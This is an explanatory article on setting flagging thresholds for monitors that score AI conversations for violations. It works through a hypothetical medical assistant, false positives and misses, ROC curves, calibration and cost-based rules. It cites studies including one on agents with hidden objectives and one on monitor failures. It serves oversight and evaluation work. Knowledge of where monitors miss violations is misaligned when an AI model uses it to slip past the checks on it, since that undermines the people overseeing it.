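# Choosing a Flagging Threshold Without Ground Truth: Weighing False Warnings Against Missed Violations

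## What a flagging threshold decides

Many organisations that run an AI system also run a monitor, a second program that reads what passes through the system and gives each case a numerical score for how suspect it looks. A case may be a conversation, a single reply, an account or an image. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above it. The threshold determines how many harmless cases the monitor flags and how many real violations it misses.

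### From a case to a score to a flag

A score can come from a language model, as in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of AI agents with hidden objectives. The monitor in that study reads the transcript of an agent's task, then gives a number from 0 to 100 for how suspicious the agent's behaviour was. Its instructions describe that number as roughly the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. They also give the reason for having a threshold, which is that human supervisors have limited time and the monitor cannot flag everything.

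Other monitors use a classifier whose output is already a probability. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, took scores from models of this kind and updated them at every step while a large language model (LLM) was still producing its output. Their alarm goes off at the first step where the score crosses the threshold. (Their scale runs the other way, with low scores for unsafe text.)

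The threshold need not be in the middle of the scale. In a forum post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer who was checking images with OpenAI's moderation tool described one that was flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. A score of 0.35 means a 35% chance of a violation only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 35% of all cases scored 0.35 are violations.

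### What a flag sets off

At its mildest, a flag only adds an entry to a log or queue. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, ran their monitor once, after the chatbot had been open to the German public for 129 days, so a flag could lead to a review but could not interrupt anyone. By contrast, *CareGuardAI* (2026), a guardrail for medical chatbots, releases a reply only if two risk scores are both at or below their thresholds. Some operators attach different actions to different levels of concern. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe a coaching tool for therapy patients that responds to low concern by asking whether the user is safe, and to high concern by pausing the conversation, showing crisis resources and notifying the therapist.

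A flag can also lead to a report to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then read them in context and may dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. The company notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Each step has its own threshold, which at the later steps is a written criterion that people apply rather than a number.

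In 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of the person later suspected of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police because it judged that the activity fell short of its higher threshold for a referral. The company said it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). After the shooting, OpenAI said it would refer the same messages under its revised criteria (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

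The number of cases reported outside the company varies a lot with the kind of violation. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the figure came without any baseline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of the year.

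### A medical assistant with two candidate thresholds

Consider a hypothetical medical assistant that holds 100,000 conversations a week. It must not advise anyone to change a prescribed dose without a clinician, and a monitor scores every conversation for that violation. Real systems have rules close to this one. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing health agents, counts a recommendation to stop prescribed medication without the provider's approval as a critical safety violation, and the Parkinson's chatbot that Lange and colleagues studied has instructions not to recommend doses at all. In one week the scores of the hypothetical assistant fall like this:

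| Score | Conversations | Strict threshold (0.9) | Loose threshold (0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 500 | flag | flag |
| 0.6 up to 0.9 | 1,500 | pass | flag |
| below 0.6 | 98,000 | pass | pass |

The operator has to choose between the strict threshold, which flags 500 conversations a week, and the loose one, which flags 2,000. The two thresholds give the same result for 98,500 of the conversations and differ only on the 1,500 in the middle row, which fall between them.

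### Four outcomes and four rates

The ground truth is the correct answer to whether a case is a violation, and it determines whether a flag is right. A label is a judgement about the case by a person or a model. It is evidence of the ground truth but may be wrong. Comparing each decision to flag or not flag with the ground truth gives four possible outcomes.

| | Violation | Not a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
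| Flag | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| No flag | false negative, or miss (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the monitor flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-violations that it lets pass. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that point to a real violation.
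- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases, the share of violations among everything the monitor reads.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are violations, depends on how common violations are, even when the monitor and threshold stay the same. If a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reviews 100,000 cases, of which 10,000 are violations, it flags 9,000 violations and 900 harmless cases, so its precision is 91%. If only 100 of the 100,000 cases are violations, it flags 90 violations and 999 harmless cases, and its precision drops to 8%.

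Something like this probably happened in a pilot of a mental wellness chatbot with 125 users, reported in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) set their safety classifier to high sensitivity. They had also excluded anyone who reported recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which must have lowered the base rate. The classifier raised ten alerts. Clinicians read each transcript within two hours and found none that called for a phone call to the user, so precision by that criterion was zero out of ten. Reviewing alerts, however many, cannot measure the classifier's sensitivity.

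Lange and colleagues checked both the conversations their monitor flagged and a sample of those it rated good. The monitor flagged 212 of 2,035 conversations. Adding those that users had complained about brought the number reviewed to 224, and neurologists confirmed five critical events among them. The team also drew 100 conversations at random from the 1,803 that the monitor had rated good, and found critical errors in four. They call this 4% a conditional false-negative rate. Its denominator is conversations rated good, not violations, so it is not one minus sensitivity. Reading it that way would make the monitor look much better than it is, because 4% of 1,803 is about 72 conversations, against five confirmed among those sent to review. This comparison is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two counts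 because they come from different sampling frames.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering a threshold only ever adds flags. Every conversation that scores at least 0.9 also scores at least 0.6, so the loose threshold keeps all 500 flags of the strict one and adds the 1,500 in the band. If an added conversation is a violation, there is one miss fewer. If it is not, there is one false positive more. No added flag can remove a false positive or create a miss, so as the threshold comes down false positives stay level or rise, and misses stay level or fall. (Precision has no such guarantee. It can go either way, depending on what the band contains.)

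This holds for a fixed set of cases with fixed scores, where a stricter threshold cannot reduce misses. Retraining the monitor or changing the prompt changes the scores, which can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Reviewers of the coaching tool found that its safety system was unnecessarily sending users with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company recalibrated the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues, most of whom work there, report fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting genuine concern. If the company changed only the thresholds, this can be true only if the conversations that the system stopped flagging contained no genuine crises, which someone would have to check by reading them.

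### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the effect of moving the threshold. It comes from signal detection theory, which radar researchers began developing in the 1940s and psychologists took up in the 1950s to study perception. The theory treats an observer's ability to tell a signal from noise as separate from their readiness to report one.

The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate and the vertical axis is sensitivity. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one case at a time, the curve steps up by 1/V for each violation and right by 1/N for each non-violation, where V and N are the numbers of violations and non-violations. It ends in the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. If the scores carry no information, the curve stays close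 to the diagonal. If every violation scores higher than every non-violation, the curve runs straight up the left edge and then across the top.

The strict and the loose threshold are two points on one such curve. If at most 1% of the 100,000 conversations are violations, the false positive rate is at most about 0.5% at the strict threshold and about 2% at the loose one, even if every flag is wrong. A specificity of 98% is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor works well. The loose threshold catches at least as large a share of the violations as the strict one, but without ground truth nobody knows either share, so nobody can yet rank the two thresholds.

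For a given score, the choice of threshold trades false warnings against missed violations. A better score catches more violations at the same false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues show this with a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. At a tolerated false-alarm rate near 0.3, a monitor that used a separate model trained to grade each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while one that used the first model's confidence in its own words caught around half.

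Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation (counting ties as half). The AUROC doesn't show where to put the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of monitors for image classifiers, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave a system unsafe. They had labelled data and first chose the threshold that maximised F1, a common average of precision and sensitivity, but in 116 of 864 experiments that threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test image. They attributed this to the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples in the data they used for tuning.

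### Why the ground truth is often missing

A live monitor has no answer key, unlike mathematics problems and standard image collections. Schirmer and colleagues list the lack of safety labels as an inherent difficulty of monitoring in deployment, and Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *K⁴*, make a similar point about programs that search computer logs for faults and attacks.

One reason is that violations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale*. If bad dosing advice were about as common in the medical assistant's conversations, someone who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find one or two cases. Someone skimming might miss even those, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages, as OpenAI notes about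 its own work on self-harm and violence.

Rules are also vaguer than they look. If the assistant tells a patient who takes 20 mg that the leaflet gives 40 mg as the maximum, that could be information or advice to take more. It might also tell someone who feels dizzy to skip tonight's tablet and ring the doctor in the morning. Two careful people could disagree about whether either reply breaks the same rule, and more data would not settle it. With threats of violence, the difficulty is judging intent. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown told CityNews, in *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), that any such system needs a threshold for deciding whether a person is role-playing, discussing a fantasy or possibly serious, and that false positives are bound to follow.

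Often only an expert can tell whether a response is wrong. The errors that Lange and colleagues found in well-rated conversations included an unsuitable drug recommendation for Parkinson's dementia and a levodopa preparation labelled as selegiline, a different Parkinson's drug. Both could pass for competent answers, and judging them required neurologists with more than ten years' experience of movement disorders. Such experts have little time to read transcripts, and they also disagree with one another. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the changes it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Star (2025) reported that the experts who rated the model's outputs agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

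What happens after a conversation is a poor substitute for expert judgment because it becomes known late or not at all. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came eight months after OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. The Parkinson's chatbot collects no names, so nobody could follow up with the user who mentioned suicidal thoughts shortly after a diagnosis and got no crisis contacts in reply. Lange and colleagues report that they deliberately kept the service anonymous even after that, because anonymity makes it easier for people to disclose such thoughts. When a flag blocks a reply, the patient never reads the advice, so there is no outcome to observe.

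## Why scores without labels cannot rank two thresholds

The operator of the medical assistant can count how many conversations fall in each score range, but not how many of them contain advice to change a dose. Many different counts of that advice fit the same scores, and which threshold does less harm overall depends on the true counts.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose the truth about the week is one of the two columns on the right.

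| Score | Conversations | Violations in World A | Violations in World B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.6 up to 0.9 | 1,500 | 15 | 300 |
| below 0.6 | 98,000 | 10 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 225 | 1,000 |

Let a false positive cost 1 unit and a miss 20. In World A the strict threshold flags 500 conversations, of which 200 are violations, so there are 300 false positives. It misses the 15 violations in the band between the two thresholds and the 10 below it, and the week costs 300 + 25 × 20 = 800. The same sum for the other cases gives:

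| | False positives | Misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World A, strict | 300 | 25 | 800 |
| World A, loose | 1,785 | 10 | 1,985 |
| World B, strict | 300 | 800 | 16,300 |
| World B, loose | 1,500 | 500 | 11,500 |

The operator should keep the strict threshold in World A but use the loose one in World B, where it saves 4,800 units a week. The ranking reverses because 1% of the band are violations in World A and 20% are in World B. But the operator sees the same 100,000 scores in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only the scores picks the same threshold in both and is wrong in one of them. To avoid this, a procedure needs either labels or assumptions about how scores relate to violations, which some statistical models make. The next section derives the share of violations at which the ranking reverses.

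The violations scoring below 0.6 do not affect the ranking. Both thresholds miss them, so the 490 more that World B has than World A add 9,800 units to the cost of each threshold.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the same point in general. It assumes we know everything about the labelled data in the old setting and everything about the unlabelled inputs in the new one, which is more than the medical operator knows. Even then, without further assumptions, we can determine a classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if that knowledge also fixes the probability of each label for each input. Measuring a classifier's accuracy can therefore be as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

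Suppose conversations with the medical assistant that look like dosing discussions become twice as common after launch. More patients may be asking about doses, while the assistant breaks the rule in such conversations as often as before. Or the assistant may have started to break the rule more often, while violations look the same as before. The unlabelled conversations can be identical in both cases even though the monitor's error rate differs. Garg and colleagues show this for data drawn from two overlapping bell curves. The two explanations there imply different error rates for every classifier, so a method that is right under one explanation is wrong under the other.

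### What flag counts and a known base rate rule out

A flag count rules out some possible results. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) counts the possible results for a test of ten cases with two possible labels. Before we see the classifier's answers, there are 286, each a combination of how many cases truly have each label and how many of those the classifier gets right. Once we know that it flagged four cases and passed six, 35 remain, because zero to four of the flags and zero to six of the passes can be right (5 × 7 = 35). These still include a perfect score and a score of zero. For the strict threshold, with 500 flags and 99,500 passes, the same calculation leaves almost 50 million possible results.

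Now suppose the operator also knows the base rate. If there are N cases, V violations and F flags, the number of true positives (TP) must satisfy

max(0, F + V − N) ≤ TP ≤ min(F, V).

For a base rate b and a flag rate f, the true positives as a share of all cases lie between max(0, f + b − 1) and min(f, b). The upper bound holds because true positives cannot outnumber either the flagged cases or the violations. The lower bound is above zero only when flags and violations together outnumber the cases, since some flagged cases must then be violations. For example, if a monitor flags 60 of 100 cases and 70 of the 100 are violations, at least 30 of the flagged cases are violations.

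With 1,000 violations in the week, the strict threshold catches between 0 and 500 of them, the loose threshold catches between 0 and 1,000, and each misses the rest. At the costs above, the strict threshold costs between 10,000 and 20,500 units and the loose one between 1,000 and 22,000.

The ranking is open, although the overlapping cost ranges alone do not prove it, because the loose threshold catches every violation the strict one does and so the two costs cannot vary independently. In World B, which has 1,000 violations, the loose threshold has the lower cost. If those violations were instead split into 400 in the top group, 20 in the band and 580 below it, the strict threshold would have the lower cost, at 12,100 against 13,180.

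An extremely low base rate can settle which threshold is better. If the whole week held only 50 violations, the loose threshold could prevent at most 50 misses, a loss of 1,000 units, and would add at least 1,450 false positives, so the strict threshold would have the lower total loss wherever the violations fell among the scores. But the base rate also depends on ground truth, so someone has to label a random sample of this assistant's conversations to estimate it.

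### Counts, gaps, stability and striking catches

Without labels, the easiest evidence to get about a threshold is the number of flags it produces. That number measures how much the monitor sends to reviewers, and it depends on the monitor's strictness as well as on the cases. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions within privacy policies, three language models judged the same 293 pairs of statements. Google's model voted "contradiction" on 6.5% of them, Anthropic's on 13.0% and OpenAI's on 16.4%. Only the models differed, so we can't infer the number of real contradictions from any one of these rates.

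Setting the threshold at a percentile makes the flag count even less informative. *K⁴*, the paper on computer logs by Chen and colleagues, describes a simple rule that flags every score above, say, the 95th percentile of the training scores. If the medical assistant's scores keep the same distribution as the training scores, that rule produces about 5,000 flags a week whether there are 225 violations or 1,000.

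A threshold placed in a gap in the histogram of scores may not separate harmless conversations from harmful ones. If most conversations score near zero and a small cluster scores high, the gap shows only that the monitor treats the two groups differently. Chen and colleagues note that the shape of the distribution depends on the detection model. Some kinds produce scores that tail off smoothly, while others produce a sharp boundary near zero with a long tail to the right.

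*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on outlier detectors, programs that score how unusual each record in a dataset is. The study compared ways of choosing among 297 versions of these detectors without labels, using 39 datasets with known outliers to check the results. One family of methods chose detectors whose high scores were well separated from the rest. Ma and colleagues gave these methods the true number of outliers to determine where to divide the scores, but the best of them still did no better than picking a detector at random, and significantly worse than always using one standard detector, the isolation forest, with random settings. They point out that a program that gave every record a 0 or a 1 at random would do well on separation.

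They also tried stability, preferring detectors whose rankings changed little when their settings changed. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks true outliers first, was about 0.38 for the stability methods, 0.34 for random choice and 0.40 for the isolation forest. So stability carries some information about which detector is better, at least on average over many datasets. But the experiment only ranked detectors and did not show where to set the threshold on any of them. Choosing detectors without labels is still an open problem according to *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026), which is about detecting faulty machines by their sound.

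A language model's scores can be stable between runs because of how it is configured. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models grade the same texts repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave a text the same grade, but they had run it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A monitor that gives each conversation the same score every time also repeats its mistakes, in both World A and World B.

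Striking catches persuade people more than any of this, and a good one does prove that the monitor can find a real violation. But in both worlds, 200 of the conversations scoring at least 0.9 are violations, and both thresholds flag all of them, so those cases don't support either threshold over the other. A catch from the band between the thresholds is more relevant, since only the loose threshold flags it. Yet World A has 15 such catches, and the loose threshold still costs more than twice as much there as the strict one.

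In *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics*, Li, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on unlabelled spending records from the US health department. They took the five most suspicious records from each detector, called these the labelled outliers, and tuned the detectors to find them. Four of the eight then found all of them. This result measures how well each detector recovers records the group had already picked, and it would be the same if every one of those records were an ordinary contract.

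For confirmation, Li and colleagues looked up one contract that several detectors had flagged. Its obligated amount, current value and potential value were all $96,270, which they considered unusual enough to warrant an investigation. That may be so, but the three amounts would also match in a contract that was fully funded at the start and had no options or amendments. They acknowledge that it is hard to assess the rates of true and false positives without labels.

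### Agreement with a second model

A second model can judge the same conversations, which comes closer to labelling than anything above. If the two models disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much less informative. Corrada-Emmanuel observes that if two judges agree on everything, no possible result is excluded, because they may be right together or wrong together. If the second model agrees that all 1,500 conversations in the band are violations, both models are still wrong about 1,485 of them in World A.

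That matters more because models don't make their mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A stronger second model may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the first.

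A larger panel has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), where models had to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong, the four judges came from only two lineages, which had different biases. One lineage tended to name an early step, and the other a late step or none. Agreement within a lineage made the judges look more reliable than they were.

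Model judges can also agree more with each other without getting any closer to the truth, so a team that tracks only their agreement could mistake the increase for progress. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a grading guide on which five model judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement.

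*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives a formula for the error that results from treating a second, imperfect medical test as the truth. The same error arises when a monitor is measured against a second model. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are violations, and the monitor has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A second model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity marks 900 violations and 990 harmless conversations, 1,890 in all. If the two make their errors independently, the monitor flags 720 of those 900 violations and about 10 of the 990 harmless conversations, so its measured sensitivity is 730 / 1,890, or 39%, instead of the true 80%. If they still err independently on violations but wrongly flag the same 990 harmless conversations, its measured sensitivity is 1,710 / 1,890, or 90%.

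In a well-known medical case, an imperfect reference made a test look more accurate than it probably was. The study behind the US authorisation of a popular rapid COVID-19 test gave false-negative rates of 8.3% in its interim results and 15.4% in its final results, but it judged the rapid test against a laboratory test that also misses infections. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, assumed that the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives no false alarms. On that assumption, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. He could put bounds on the true rate only because other research had measured the laboratory test's own errors, whereas an operator with two monitors and no labels has no such measurements for either monitor.

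### Scores that are meant to be probabilities

World A and World B would be unfair examples if the monitor's scores were calibrated probabilities, because neither world could then occur. Between 60% and 90% of the conversations in the band, or 900 to 1,350, would be violations. The loose threshold would prevent at least 900 misses and add at most 600 false positives, so it would be clearly better with each miss weighted at 20.

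This is correct, and the argument works without labels for the current week. But it assumes that the scores are calibrated, and whether they are depends on ground truth. To check, someone has to label conversations with similar scores and count the violations. Telling a language model to report a probability, as in *Spilling the Beans*, does not make its scores calibrated.

The monitor's developers may have checked its calibration on their own labelled data, but that evidence may not carry over to a new setting. Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on one source of data are generally not calibrated on another, and a change in the base rate alone is enough to cause this. Suppose one in ten conversations in the developers' test set was a violation, and the scores were perfectly calibrated there. A score of 0.6 then meant odds of 1.5 to 1 that a conversation was a violation, which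 is 13.5 times the odds of 1 to 9 in the whole set. If only one in a thousand conversations is a violation after launch, and violations and harmless conversations otherwise look the same as before, the odds at that score fall to 13.5 to 999. The probability of a violation drops from 60% to 1.3%, close to the 1% of the band in World A.

Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new setting without new labels. On labelled data from the old setting, they choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. They then use the share of unlabelled cases below the same cut-off in the new setting as their estimate of the new error rate. Across a range of vision and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, their own proof implies that the method must fail for some kinds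 of change between settings.

However, even a perfect estimate of accuracy can favor the wrong threshold. In World B, the strict threshold makes 1,100 errors and the loose one makes 2,000, so the strict threshold is more accurate (98.9% against 98.0%), but its total loss is 4,800 units higher. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it gives misses and false positives equal weight.

### What the operator can say before anyone labels a case

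The workload is known exactly. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the strict threshold takes 83 hours a week and the loose one 333. The operator also knows that the loose threshold has no more misses and no fewer false positives than the strict one, but can put only wide bounds on the size of either change:

| Effect of moving from strict to loose | From the scores alone | World A | World B |
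| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags added | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Misses prevented | 0 to 1,500 | 15 | 300 |
| False positives added | 0 to 1,500 | 1,485 | 1,200 |
| Change in cost | from 30,000 saved to 1,500 added | 1,185 added | 4,800 saved |

The scores give no reason to think a band full of violations is as likely as a band with almost none, so a possible saving 20 times the possible loss does not justify the loose threshold. The scores cannot determine sensitivity either. The loose threshold's sensitivity is 96% in World A and 50% in World B.

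Published results are not good evidence that this problem has been solved. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024), a survey of programs that look for faults in sensor data, found that most publications choose their threshold in a way that disregards real-world conditions. *DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025) reports that several methods described as unsupervised use labelled data to set their thresholds. Borrowing a setup that did well elsewhere is also risky. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) tested 672 combinations of data, detector and preparation, and could not recommend one approach for all the datasets because results varied so much between them.

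Even a few labels can help. The *DQS* experiments used simulated recordings of a car's powertrain. A simulated expert labelled small batches of recordings, and a search over those labels set the threshold. Every method of choosing which recordings to label led to better detection than the threshold set without labels, even when the expert mislabelled some of them.

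## Deriving the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The ranking of the strict and loose thresholds reverses at some number of violations in the band between 15 (World A) and 300 (World B). That number depends only on how bad a false positive and a miss each are.

### The break-even share

Suppose a band contains n cases and a share q of them are violations. Lowering the threshold from the top of the band to the bottom prevents qn misses, which cost C_FN each, and adds (1 − q)n false positives, which cost C_FP each. The move lowers the total cost if

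q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP,

which is the same as

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With a cost of 1 for a false warning and 20 for a missed violation, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%. The medical assistant's band has 1,500 conversations, and 1/21 of that is 71.4, so the loose threshold costs less if at least 72 of them are violations. That is true in World B, which has 300 violations (20%), but not in World A, which has 15 (1%).

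By the same inequality, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP, is above (1 − q) / q, the number of harmless cases in the band for each violation. This break-even ratio is 99 in World A and 4 in World B. An operator who is sure that the cost ratio is below 4 should therefore keep the strict threshold in both worlds, and one who is sure that it is above 99 should use the loose one in both. At a ratio of 20, the choice depends on the band's share of violations, and the operator needs expert labels from the band to know that share.

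The decision to lower the threshold should depend on the share of violations among the cases that the lower threshold adds, not among all the cases it flags. In World A, the loose threshold has a precision of 10.8% (215 violations among 2,000 flags), well above 4.8%, yet it costs more than the strict one. The 200 violations that score at least 0.9 raise its precision, but the strict threshold catches those too.

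The rule compares only two thresholds, so the better of them may not be the best available. If most of the violations in World B's band score above 0.75, a threshold of 0.75 might be better than both. To find out, the operator would apply the rule to narrower bands.

### Calibrated scores and likelihood ratios

If the scores are calibrated, each score equals the share of violations among cases with that score. The operator should then flag every case that scores at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false warning and C_FN is the cost of a missed violation. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this from the principle that each decision should have the lowest expected cost. He notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

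If a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs 20, a calibrated monitor for the medical assistant should flag everything scoring 0.048 or higher, which is far below both candidate thresholds. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.9 would make sense only if a false positive cost nine times as much as a miss, and 0.6 only if it cost one and a half times as much. Hardly anyone would choose those costs for dangerous dosing advice. The candidates are still reasonable in Worlds A and B because the scores there are not calibrated.

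A different form of the rule helps when the developers have measured how scores are distributed among violations and among harmless cases, but the base rate has changed. The likelihood ratio of a score is its frequency among violations divided by its frequency among non-violations. With a base rate b, the operator should flag a case if

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − b) / b × C_FP / C_FN.

A band's likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve between the two thresholds. In World A, the band contains 6.7% of all violations and 1.5% of all non-violations, so the slope is 4.5, which is below the formula's minimum of 22. In World B, the slope is 25, which is above the minimum of 5. These comparisons lead to the same choices as before.

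The monitor from the previous section has scores calibrated on a test set where one conversation in ten is a violation. Suppose violations and harmless conversations each look the same after launch as they did in the test set, and only the share of violations changes. With costs of 1 for a false warning and 20 for a missed violation, the right threshold on the monitor's scale is about 0.35 if the share is 1%, and about 0.85 if it is 0.1%.

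### The costs hidden in common defaults

Many people set thresholds without mentioning costs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that any threshold is optimal for some cost ratio, so these people have implicitly assumed one.

Using a threshold of 0.5 on calibrated scores, or choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy, treats false warnings and missed violations as equally bad. This is common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure, and more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used it.

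Another popular default is to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which is the same as maximising Youden's J, their sum minus one. Catching one more violation raises sensitivity by 1/V, where V is the number of violations. One more false positive lowers specificity by 1/N, where N is the number of non-violations. Maximising the sum therefore treats a miss as N/V times as bad as a false positive. This implied cost ratio equals (1 − base rate) / base rate, so it is 99 when 1% of cases are violations and 999 when 0.1% are.

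Smits shows the effect with two invented groups of 120 people. A test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, but a quarter of one group has the disease, compared with three quarters of the other. Youden's J gives the same cut-off for both groups. In the group with less disease, choosing it means treating one missed patient as being as bad as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed, and in the other group the ratio is reversed. An index that counts the two errors as equally bad gives different cut-offs. Smits thinks it unlikely that anyone's view of the errors changes like this between populations. He accepts that J can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, but objects to using it by default.

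Youden's J gives equal weight to the two error rates, which means equal weight for the errors themselves only if half of all cases are positive. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) still mistakenly describes J as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives a corrected version of J, which multiplies specificity by (1 − base rate) / base rate and by C_FP / C_FN before adding it to sensitivity.

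F1 is harder to interpret, because the costs it assumes depend on how well the monitor performs. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 and a miss counts 1.5 times as much as a false positive. If a worse monitor reaches only 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and a miss counts 9 times as much as a false positive, even though the harm from each error is the same as before.

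The decision on one case can also depend on the other cases in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if that is the highest probability in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other case has 0.5, because the threshold there is about a third. They also prove that flagging everything maximises the expected F1 if the scores carry no information. This may partly explain why Dang and colleagues, who tuned image monitors on F1, so often ended up with a monitor that rejected every image.

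For two candidate thresholds, F1 rises with the lower one if the band's share of violations is above half of the F1 at the higher one. This makes it possible to work out the cost ratio that each default assumes for the medical assistant:

| Criterion | Assumed cost ratio, World A | Assumed cost ratio, World B | Choice in World A | Choice in World B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest cost, with costs 1 and 20 | 20 | 20 | strict | loose |
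| Highest accuracy | 1 | 1 | strict | strict |
| Highest sensitivity plus specificity | 443 | 99 | loose | loose |
| Highest F1 | 2.6 | 6.5 | strict | loose |

F1 selects the threshold that does less total harm in both worlds, but only by luck. In World B it selects the loose threshold, which would still do less harm if a miss were 5 times as harmful as a false positive, but if a miss were only 3 times as harmful, the strict threshold would be better.

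### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors of its Gemini probes

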